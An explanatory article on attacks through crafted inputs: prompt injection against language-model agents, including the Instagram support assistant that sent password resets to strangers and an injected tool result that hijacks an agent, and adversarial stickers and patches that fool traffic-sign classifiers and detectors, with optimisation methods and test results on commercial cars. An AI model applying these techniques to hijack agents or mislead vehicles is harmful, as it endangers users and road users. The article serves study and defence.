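# Prompt Injection and Adversarial Stickers: How Crafted Inputs Hack AI Systems That Act Without a Human Check

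## Hacking a system through what it reads and sees

Prompt injection and adversarial stickers are two ways of attacking an AI system through its input. An adversarial sticker is a printed pattern stuck on a real object, such as a road sign, so that an image-recognition model misidentifies the object while a person still recognises it. Prompt injection is text from an outsider that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, follows against the intent of the people it serves. The field of adversarial machine learning studies both, along with other attacks that exploit how AI models learn from data.

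In the simplest case, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. In 84.8% of the video frames, an image model they had built misread the sign in the way they had chosen.

In the other case, strangers opened a chat with Instagram's AI support assistant in the spring of 2026, gave it their own email addresses and asked for help getting into other people's accounts. Meta, which owns Instagram, confirmed in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, that the system had sent password reset links to addresses supplied this way.

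In both cases, the attackers used inputs that the system was built to accept. A sign reader takes in pictures of signs, and a support assistant takes in messages from strangers. The researchers did not change the image model's code, and the Instagram takeovers involved no malware, stolen password or insider help, according to IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions*. Passwords and firewalls keep outsiders away from the private parts of a system, but these attacks came through the parts open to the public. Here, a crafted input is text, an image or an object that an attacker makes to cause an AI system to err in the attacker's favour.

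### What a classifier does

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. An image classifier takes a grid of pixels, each of which is a few numbers for colour. It passes these numbers through a long series of calculations, whose constants (the model's parameters) come from training on many examples with known answers. The calculations produce a score for every category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. For a picture of a stop sign, a classifier might give 0.92 to "stop", 0.05 to "yield" and 0.03 to "speed limit 45", so the label is "stop".

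Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, write this compactly. If *x* is the input and *f(x)* the list of scores, the predicted label is

ŷ(x) = arg max_c f(x)_c

which means the category *c* with the largest score. An attacker adds a change *r*, the perturbation, to get a new input x′ = x + r. An untargeted attack succeeds when ŷ(x′) is anything other than the true label. A targeted attack succeeds only when ŷ(x′) is one particular wrong label that the attacker picked beforehand, which is harder and usually more useful.

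The formula only requires the score for "speed limit 45" to exceed the score for "stop"; x′ doesn't have to look like a speed limit sign to anyone. An adversarial example is an input that achieves this while a person would still classify it correctly. Painting a stop sign black would also defeat the classifier, but the result isn't an adversarial example because it would defeat drivers too.

### What a language model does with a prompt

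A language model continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a score for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The prompt is the text the model starts with.

In a commercial product, several parties contribute to the text a language model reads. The operator, the organisation that deploys the system, writes standing instructions called the system prompt, which might tell the model to act as a financial assistant and keep its answers short. The user's message follows, and the surrounding software may add relevant documents or web pages. The model receives all of it as one sequence, with no separate channels for instructions and data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many of the security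 weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separation.

A language model that only produces text can mislead its reader, but it needs a tool to take an action such as resetting a password. A tool is a function, such as sending an email or making a payment, that ordinary software runs when the model's output calls for it. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, generally in a loop. The model outputs a tool's name and inputs, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then chooses the next step.

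An outsider can attack through the loop because a tool's result can contain text that the outsider wrote. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built test scenarios of this kind in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In one of them, an agent has tools for arranging tutoring and recording health data. The user asks for a tutoring session, and the agent books it. If the booking tool returns an ordinary confirmation, the agent reports back to the user. But if the confirmation contains an injected instruction that works, the agent next records somebody's vital signs, which the user never asked for.

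Text of this sort is untrusted content, which means anything the system reads that someone other than its operator or user could have written. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in this content, whereas in direct prompt injection the attacker types it to the system, as the strangers on Instagram did. The victim of an indirect injection is often the agent's own user, who has done nothing unusual.

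A jailbreak is a related technique in which a user gets a model to break its safety rules, for instance by giving instructions it would normally refuse to give. Kurakin and colleagues treat jailbreaks and prompt injection as different problems, although the two share some methods, because in a jailbreak the user is the adversary.

### The attacker's position

Readers learn very little from a report that an attack "works," because it could mean that a laboratory with the model's full design succeeded once or that an amateur with a phone succeeds every time.

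These attacks differ in what the attacker can change. Eykholt and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter objects beside the road but has no control over the vehicle's systems. In a direct attack on a chatbot, the attacker controls only their own messages. In an indirect injection, the attacker needs to control a resource that the model will later read, such as a web page or a shared document, and may never contact the system.

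Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they have complete access to its structure and parameters and can calculate which changes to the input will change its scores most. The stop-sign experiment was white-box, so it shows what an attacker with that access could do to that classifier, but not whether someone without it could do the same to a car on sale. Eykholt and colleagues defend the choice partly by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close approximation of a vehicle's model.

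In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's outputs, but these can be enough to guide the attack. For example, the attacker can submit an image, note the score for "stop", alter the image slightly, and keep the alteration if the score falls. Some methods need only the predicted label, not the score. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

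A transfer attack can avoid even those queries. The attacker builds or downloads a substitute model, crafts a white-box attack on it, and then uses the result against the real target. This can work because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories. Substitutes for language models are readily available because several developers publish their models' parameters. However, Kurakin and colleagues cite recent work in which attacks that rely on white-box calculations did worse against larger and newer language models. Keeping a model secret slows an attacker down, but it is unwise to rely on secrecy for much more than that.

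Many attackers work without the mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect people's passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made these examples by cropping, masking and blurring, which anyone can do with a basic image editor.

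Repeated attempts can give an attacker a good chance of success even when each one rarely works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^k, or about 63% for a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent. Some targets may resist every variation of a given trick, which lowers the figure, while an attacker who studies each failure raises it. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. Someone typing to a public chatbot can adapt within minutes, but someone who hides text in a web page may never find out whether an agent read it.

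Researchers summarise results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. What the rate means depends heavily on the unit counted. The 84.8% for the stop sign is a share of video frames, so it does not directly measure the share of journeys on which a car would fail to stop. Kurakin and colleagues count 100 scenarios, and their automated attacker may try many versions of its text within each one. A scenario counts as lost if any version succeeds, so a low rate there is a stronger result for the defender than the same rate over single attempts. They also count hijacking whether or not it causes harm. The attacker's goal in each scenario is an unrelated action that need not hurt anybody, which they chose so that a model could not score well merely by recognising dangerous requests.

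Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' goals into making a system act against its purpose, extracting private information, putting the system out of service, and getting around restrictions on its use. One injection can serve more than one of these goals. For example, an injection that makes an email assistant forward its owner's messages to a stranger both makes the assistant act against its purpose and extracts private information.

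### Failures of other kinds

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker slips material into the data from which a model learns, or tampers with the model itself, and the model comes out different. Attackers tried this on Gmail's spam filter, sending millions of emails in the hope that the filter would learn the wrong lesson from them. A crafted input leaves the model as it was. Peel the stickers off the stop sign and the same classifier will read it as well as it ever did. (Some attacks combine the two, by training a model to misbehave whenever a particular pattern appears and then showing it the pattern.)

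An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in code that a programmer can find and correct. The Instagram case is on the border between such a flaw and prompt injection. Meta maintains that the assistant "functioned as intended" and that separate code, because of a bug, failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* classes the episode as prompt injection and relays a security site's diagnosis of a "confused deputy", a program led to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

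The two descriptions are compatible. The assistant could start a password reset, a stranger asked it to, and the code that should have blocked the reset did not. But if Meta's account is right, a working address check would have stopped the reset links whatever the stranger typed. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger of giving a chatbot powers without safeguards than of how easily language models are deceived.

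AI systems also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. One of the two sign classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues built had an accuracy of 91% on its test set, so it got about one picture in eleven wrong without any tampering. Unlike these accidental errors, an attack lets someone choose which sign the classifier gets wrong and, if the attack is targeted, what it mistakes the sign for. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its safety against a deliberate attack.

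### Where a person stands

Whether a model's error has real-world effects depends on who, if anyone, can catch it first. There are four broad arrangements, and they apply to individual actions more than to whole systems. For example, the same support assistant might answer questions unchecked but need a person's approval for refunds.

The strictest human check is approval before action, where nothing the system proposes takes effect until a person, the "human in the loop", agrees. Under supervision, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene, like a driver in a car that steers itself. That helps only if the person notices the problem and reacts before the damage is done. With review afterwards, someone examines the action once it has taken effect, perhaps because a victim complained. Some deployments involve no person at any point.

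Reviewing an AI system's action afterwards helps only to the extent that the action can be reversed. An operator can reinstate a wrongly closed account but can't undo the disclosure of a private message to a stranger. The Decoder reported that some short, valuable Instagram usernames changed hands within minutes and went up for resale, while the manual process for disputing a stolen account reportedly took days.

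Human review makes an attack less likely to succeed. Let *p* be the chance that a crafted input steers the model into proposing the attacker's action, and *q* the chance that the reviewer lets the proposal through. The attack succeeds with probability *p* × *q*. If the input works one time in five and the reviewer stops nine bad proposals in ten, the attacker succeeds 2% of the time. Without the reviewer, *q* is 1 and the attacker succeeds 20% of the time. Vassilev and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which model output becomes a command "executed without any human supervision".

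A human reviewer who sees the same odd request five times in a morning may become suspicious, but an automatic process will flag the repetition only if someone has programmed it to. An attacker who finds an input that works can therefore keep using it. The Instagram takeovers began around April 17, according to the official listing cited in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026). Meta says it discovered the flaw on May 31, more than six weeks later.

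## How a sticker makes a classifier misread a sign

The stickers on the stop sign descend from a discovery about digital images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. (A neural network is a model that passes its input through layers of simple calculations. Nearly all modern image classifiers are of this kind.) They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. If *x* is the picture, *r* the change and *y\** the wrong label that the attacker wants, the search is

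minimise ‖r‖ subject to ŷ(x + r) = y\* and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

Here ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change. The last condition keeps every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), so the result is still a picture.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) summarizes work in which the changes to some collections of photographs were too small for people to see. The same altered picture also often fooled networks with a different design or different training data, which makes transfer attacks possible.

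Keeping the size of the change, ‖r‖, small is a proxy for requiring that a person would still classify the picture correctly. This is reasonable when the change is invisible, but a sticker is visible, so its designer has to meet the requirement another way.

### Why small changes add up

Early guesses blamed the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks, meaning that their output can bend sharply as the input changes. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the cause was closer to the opposite, and they began with a classifier that has no bends at all. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

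score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where *b* is a constant. Say that a positive score means "stop" and a negative score means something else. Take a picture of 1,000 pixels whose weights all have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and suppose the clean picture scores +0.8. The attacker slightly darkens every pixel with a positive weight and slightly brightens every pixel with a negative one, moving each by 0.1. One pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. But a thousand of them lower it by 1.0, to −0.2, and the classifier no longer reads "stop".

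The direction of the changes matters much more than their size. If the attacker brightened or darkened each pixel at random, most of the effects on the score would cancel out, and it would typically move by about 0.03. This is why a classifier can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify a picture that looks cleaner.

If no pixel may move by more than ε, the most damaging change is r = −ε sign(w), which moves every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε × m × n, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of pixels. The same ε therefore does more damage in a high-resolution picture, which has more pixels.

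A sticker has a different limit, as it covers few pixels but can change each of them a great deal. Suppose it covers 50 of the 1,000 pixels and can change each by up to 1, say from white to black. If each pixel has a weight of 0.01, the shift is 50 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.5. The score stays positive, at +0.3, and the attack fails. If the same sticker covers 50 pixels with weights of 0.03 instead, the shift is 1.5, the score drops to −0.7 and the attack succeeds. A large part of designing a sticker is therefore finding where the weights are large.

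Real image classifiers are not linear, so they have no single list of weights to read off. An attacker with white-box access can calculate a local substitute, the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the gradient as if it were a list of weights:

r = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

*J* is the loss, which measures how far the network's answer is from the correct label *y*, and θ is the network's parameters. The method takes one step that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, a simple linear-type classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. People could still read those digits easily. Goodfellow and colleagues also demonstrated the method on GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, with an ε of 0.007,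 about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

The researchers also tried to reduce these errors by adding freshly made adversarial examples to the training data. The deeper network's error rate on fast-gradient examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, as the coin-tossing calculation would suggest. But the network trained on adversarial examples was still very confident when it was wrong (81.4% on average). The test also used the same type of attack as the training, so it is little evidence that the training would protect against a sticker.

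The linear explanation was widely accepted for some years, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described it as "currently generally accepted". It assumes that the network behaves in a nearly linear way around the picture under attack, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of that assumption. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into a huge number of regions and are exactly linear only within each one. The test found many such regions between a picture and its adversarial version, and more of them in the fast-gradient direction than in random directions. So the arithmetic above correctly shows how small changes can accumulate, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail. Attackers can use the method without a full explanation.

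### Making the change survive a camera

A digital attack doesn't carry over to the street by itself. A camera may not register very faint changes, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. Digital attacks also tend to alter the whole picture, including the trees behind the sign, which nobody with a roll of stickers can control. Eykholt and colleagues built their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), around these problems. It searches for the change *r* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

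λ‖M·r‖ + NPS + averageᵢ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·r)), y\* )

Here the loss *J* measures how far the classifier's output is from the attacker's chosen label instead of the correct one, so reducing it pushes the classifier towards "speed limit 45".

RP2 averages the loss over many images *xᵢ* of the sign because the attacker cannot know where the camera will be. Some are real photographs taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and software produces more by cropping the images, changing their brightness and distorting them. *Tᵢ* applies the same transformation to the sticker as to the sign, so if the sign appears rotated, the sticker rotates with it. A pattern that works only from straight ahead at ten feet will have a high average loss.

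*M* is the mask, a grid of ones where the sticker may go and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by it removes any change outside the permitted area. The term λ‖M·r‖ penalises large changes, and λ sets how heavily. The researchers shaped the mask like graffiti, reasoning that people see vandalised signs so often that they ignore them. That is plausible, but the experiments tested classifiers, not drivers.

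The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the sticker, the algorithm measures its distance from every printable colour and multiplies these distances together. If the colour exactly matches a printable one, one distance is zero, so the product is zero and the colour adds no penalty. The score is the sum of these products for all the colours in the sticker.

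Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the mask's position affected the results, so they searched for good positions in two stages. They first let the perturbation cover the entire sign, but measured its size with the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes. This measure favours solutions that change only a few places, so the changes cluster where the classifier is most vulnerable. In the linear example, these would be the pixels with weights of 0.03. The researchers then put a sticker-shaped mask over those places and ran the optimisation again with the L2 norm, which is based on squared changes and doesn't favour concentrating them in a few places.

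### What the road-sign tests measured

Both of the team's own classifiers followed standard designs. LISA-CNN is a small network trained on the 17 most common signs in a set of American road-sign images. GTSRB-CNN, which was 95.7% accurate, was trained on German signs, but the researchers replaced the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop signs to put stickers on. The attacks on both classifiers were white-box.

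LISA-CNN classified a real stop sign with black and white rectangles on it as "speed limit 45" in all 15 laboratory images, which were taken from between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Some of the results were close. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, for example, the score was 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop". A different design, with stickers shaped like graffiti words, worked in only 10 of the 15 positions, and all the failures were at 10 feet or less.

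For the drive-by test, the researchers fixed a phone to a car and drove at up to 20 miles per hour along a straight road towards the sign, starting about 250 feet away. They ran the classifier on every tenth frame of the video, and the 84.8% figure comes from this test. Against GTSRB-CNN, similar stickers produced "speed limit 80" in 80% of the stationary images and 87.5% of the drive-by frames. A frame counted as a success only if the classifier had read the clean sign correctly under the same conditions, so its ordinary mistakes were excluded. A sticker also worked on a microwave oven, making Inception-v3, a widely used classifier that the team had not trained, label it as a phone in 9 images out of 10.

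The team greatly simplified the test by cropping each picture around the sign by hand before giving it to the classifier. With partly random crops, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time against LISA-CNN and 60% against GTSRB-CNN. They produced a wrong label of any kind in 90% and 100% of images, respectively.

### The objection that a car must first find the sign

A vehicle needs a detector because nobody crops the signs out of its view of the road by hand. A detector is a model that finds and labels the objects in a scene, drawing a box around each. Four researchers at the University of Illinois thought that using a detector made a great difference. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) had already reported that the physical attacks of the time did not disrupt detection from a moving platform, probably because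 each pattern worked only within a small range of distances.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Eykholt team's published pictures and videos of stickered stop signs. Both detected the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a classifier might be easier to fool than a detector. Cropping a picture tightly to the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the stickers may have faced less variation than the drive-by test implied. The classifiers also worked on images of just 32 by 32 pixels, in which a few altered pixels matter a lot. A detector's boxes are never quite accurate, so the pattern appears in a slightly different position within the box each time, which could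 disrupt it. The detector can also use the surroundings of the sign as further evidence. The researchers said that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

The object detector YOLO v2 divides the picture into 19 × 19 = 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. For each box, it estimates the confidence that the box contains an object and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. Hiding a stop sign is difficult because the attacker must push the "stop sign" score below the detection threshold in every box, and one box above the threshold is enough for a detection.

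Three of the four objectors soon fooled detectors themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), they lowered Faster R-CNN's average "stop sign" score across frames from many videos. Tiny changes were enough for a single picture, but a pattern that worked across many views had to be far more conspicuous. Patterns that worked digitally often failed in print. Of three printed signs, only the one with the most extreme pattern had much effect. Faster R-CNN detected it in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a smaller, ordinary stop sign nearby. When the researchers confined the changes to a small region, as a sticker would, the attack worked only occasionally. They concluded that the detector's box-prediction step acts as a natural defence.

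They also found that crude image cleaning, such as shrinking a picture and enlarging it again, defeated the tiny changes but not the large patterns. Lu and colleagues suggest that the two work differently. Tiny changes work because many small numerical effects add up, as in the linear example, and they are easily disrupted. A large pattern is more like something the network recognises, so it still works after the image is cleaned.

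The Eykholt team gave its own answer first in a short *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) and then in full in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). They replaced the loss in RP2 with the highest "stop sign" probability in any box, so that the algorithm always targeted the box most likely to be detected as a stop sign. They also moved and rotated the sign at random during the search, because early patterns had failed as soon as the sign changed position, and they smoothed the pattern so that it would work from a distance.

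The researchers tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers. They designed both to fool YOLO v2, using full access to the model, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attacks transferred. Each figure is the share of video frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

| Detector | Attack | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
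| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These results show that a sticker can hide a sign from a detector. But the recordings began only 30 feet from the sign, and the percentages, unlike those of the 2017 tests, include any frames in which the detector would have missed a clean sign anyway. The bottom row comes closest to the situation of a real attacker, who uses stickers outdoors and cannot see inside the model. In that test, the detector still found the sign in about four frames out of five. Eykholt and colleagues note that a real system would generally act on a majority of its predictions, and the stickers could change that majority for YOLO v2 but not for Faster R-CNN outdoors. They tested only the detectors and left tests on cars for later work.

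The same team also made stickers that YOLO v2 detected as stop signs when there were none. On a cupboard and an office wall, the stickers worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. A falsely detected stop sign could be a nuisance to traffic, though the researchers call these results preliminary.

Hiding a sign is an untargeted attack. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes a targeted one on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each region. Wiyatno and colleagues explain that the method attacks the classification of every proposed region at once, averaging over simulated distances and angles much as RP2 does. The detector labelled the resulting printed stop sign, with high confidence, as a person. The attack also worked in drive-by tests, but it replaced the whole face of the sign, which supports the view of Lu and colleagues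 that fooling detectors requires bigger changes.

### One sticker for any sign

All these attacks need a separate design for each kind of sign. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for a plain black or white rectangle that would cause an error when placed in the same position on any sign. They overlaid the outlines of several signs to find the area common to all of them, tried a sticker at every position within it, and kept the position that gave the highest average confidence in a wrong label. They repeated this with stickers measuring from 5% to 50% of the sign's width and height, one or two at a time. The method uses no gradients, so an attacker needs only the classifier's outputs.

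Etim and Szefer tried six combinations of sticker colour and number on each of three signs (stop, yield and merge). The classifier misread the sign in 16 of the 18 cases, and in 15 of those it labelled the sign "pedestrian crossing". Etim and Szefer cannot explain why that label is so common, and the attacker cannot choose a different one.

Three signs are too few to support the word "universal". Etim and Szefer used one Street View image of each sign and added the stickers digitally, so they didn't test whether the effect survives printing, photographing or a change of viewpoint. They attacked only LISA-CNN, a classifier that doesn't have to find the sign first, so the objection about detectors applies fully here. The most effective single black sticker measured 40% by 50% of the sign, or a fifth of the rectangle around it. At that size, it is hard to tell how much of the error comes from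 a weakness specific to the classifier and how much from covering up the sign.

### Printed patches and plain squares

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (February 2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, tested patches that look like pictures of things instead of noise. They started with an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and set it to produce a peacock, a dog or a bear. They then adjusted the numbers rather than the pixels to lower a detector's confidence in "stop" as far as possible. Because the patch stays within the range of images the generator can produce, it tends to look more natural and to print well.

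Researchers stuck the printed patches to a stop sign in front of a small research car running YOLOv5n, a compact modern detector. They had designed the patches on a larger version of the same detector, trained on the same data. At 0.30 metres, the detector's average confidence for the clean sign was 0.78, and the large patches lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36. At 0.90 metres, they lowered confidence by about 0.01 or less, because the patch fills less of the camera's view from further away.

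Plain squares of the same size produced much of the same effect. At 0.30 metres, a large white square lowered the confidence by 0.27 and a black one by 0.23, so the optimised pattern added to the effect, but by less than the full drop suggests. At 0.60 metres, the black square lowered confidence more than any of the three pictures. D'Urso and colleagues conclude that tests of physical patches should always include plain squares, since a drop in confidence may come from covering the sign rather than from the pattern.

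A drop in confidence is also a weaker result than a missed sign. The lowest average confidence with the large patches was about 0.40 (at 0.38 metres), and whether that counts as a detection depends on the operator's threshold. The car and the sign stood still during the measurements. D'Urso and colleagues leave to future work whether a moving car would brake later or stop in the wrong place.

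## From a misread sign to a car that misbehaves

A wrong label in one frame of video passes through other software before it can affect how a car drives. A detector searches each camera frame for signs, and tracking software links the detections of a sign from frame to frame, so an occasional miss does little harm. Some systems then store the sign in a longer-lasting memory or compare it with a map. A driver-assistance system may only show the sign on the dashboard and leave the driver to act on it. In a self-driving car, the result goes to a planner, the software that sets the car's speed and path, including when to brake.

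A few correct detections can be enough to make a car stop at a sign, even if its detector misses the sign in most frames. But the car may drive through if even a few misses come when it should be starting to brake. Researchers therefore distinguish an attack's component-level success, where the model's output is wrong, from its system-level success, where the vehicle displays or does the wrong thing.

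### An early test on a production car

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) attacked the sign reader of a production car without knowing anything about its model. They designed altered speed-limit signs to fool their own classifiers and relied on the signs also fooling the car, an effect called transfer. At first they expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work on the car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs to find the ones that did would have been expensive.

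The researchers solved this by displaying about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographing them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and running the photographs through a second classifier. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it could read the ordinary version. The researchers chose the final signs from these by hand, printed them and set them up around a test track in the Negev desert. They drove the car past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h for several laps, recording the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network.

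Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a success if the system reported the speed they had chosen or froze for about a minute, an effect they hadn't expected. They counted it as a failure if the system didn't react to the sign, because ignoring a tampered sign is a reasonable response.

The result showed that a transfer attack could work on a commercial product. But the 40% is a share of signs that had already passed a demanding selection, and the rate would probably have been much lower had the researchers printed all 1,500. They replaced whole signs instead of adding stickers, and they tested only one car. They recorded the sign reader's output but not whether the car changed speed.

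### Four cars on a car-park roof

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test on commercial vehicles. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024 and tried to stop them from detecting signs. The cars were four of five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four, or which result belongs to which car.

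One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limits, and one could read both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers tried three published attacks on each: Robust Physical Perturbations, in its version for detectors, and two later methods known as SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They designed each attack twice, once using the detector YOLO v5 and once using Faster R-CNN, for a total of 30 combinations. The original teams had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers, with advice from those teams.

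The researchers drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof, starting about 50 metres away, and repeated every test three times. They counted a hiding attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, that meant before the car passed it. The speed-limit readers showed a new limit only once the car was passing the sign, so the researchers checked for it then.

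All the cars displayed the ordinary signs in every run. Two of the 30 attack combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 had no effect in any run, a success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the same three attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% when transferred between research models.

Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the car that could read both stop and speed-limit signs. One used Robust Physical Perturbations designed on Faster R-CNN. The car missed the sign on every drive, although that method's stickers had hidden the sign in only 18.9% of frames in its original outdoor transfer test. The same car displayed the speed-limit sign correctly under all six attacks. FTE, which had fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle in its own paper, failed on all four cars.

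So a published attack can reliably defeat the sign reader in one of these cars, while the reader in another may have resisted everything the researchers tried. The average of 6.67% describes neither car well. It is also hard to compare with the older figure of 51.6%, which comes from counting video frames rather than combinations of car, sign and attack.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands. The researchers tested only one model from each of four brands, and a brand may not use the same system in all its models. Three runs in similar afternoon sunshine is also a small sample, though the researchers point out that earlier tests of these attacks on commercial cars used only one run.

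### A memory for signs

While looking for the cause of so many failures, Wang and colleagues found that some cars kept a sign in memory long after it had gone from view. They parked a car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object for no more than about three seconds after losing sight of it.

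In every run, three of the four cars kept the sign in memory for the full minute, even when it had been displayed for just one second. A stored stop sign stayed on the dashboard until the car had passed the sign's position, and a stored speed limit appeared as the car passed it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization because the system deletes a sign based on the car's position rather than on elapsed time.

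Because the system stores a sign after a single detection, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must prevent detection at every moment of the car's approach. An attacker who wants to invent one needs only a single false detection, which the system stores as it would a real sign.

Suppose that there are *n* moments at which the system could store a sign, and that the attack works at each with probability *p*. If the moments are independent, the chances of success are

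hiding: pⁿ

inventing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An inventing attack that works only 20% of the time at each moment is much more likely to affect the car, with an overall success probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

The formula simplifies by treating each moment as independent. Two views of a sign taken a fraction of a second apart are very similar, so an attack that works in one will usually work in the other. If success at one moment guaranteed success at every other, the hiding attack would work 90% of the time and the inventing attack 20%, the same as if there were no memory. Success rates on real drives should fall between these figures and those from the formula.

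The number of moments matters just as much. Wang and colleagues calculate it as *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance from which the detector can find the sign, *v* is the car's speed, and *t* is how long the system must see the sign before storing it. They know that one second is long enough, but they don't know the minimum. For a sign visible from 30 metres and a car travelling at 30 mph, one second gives about two moments, and a hiding attack with *p* = 0.9 succeeds about 80% of the time. A twentieth of a second gives about 45 moments, and the same attack succeeds less than 1% of the time.

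To allow for this uncertainty, the researchers averaged over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. They applied the resulting formula to new outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks, each of which had full access to the detector it targeted.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | 56.8% | 6.6% |
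| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The first attack loses so much because its success varies with distance. It hid the sign in all frames between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of those between 5 and 10 metres, so the detector can still find the sign as the car gets close. Wang and colleagues also measured a version of SIB that makes the detector report stop signs that aren't there. It was weaker per frame than the hiding version, but its overall success, calculated with the formula, was 87.6%, against 45.1% for hiding.

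It is doubtful that memory explains why 28 combinations failed on the roof, though Wang and colleagues suggest it as a major factor. In their tests, the one car without the memory resisted all six attacks on it, and the one car that the attacks fooled had the memory. The commercial detectors may have been different enough from YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN that most of the attacks did not transfer.

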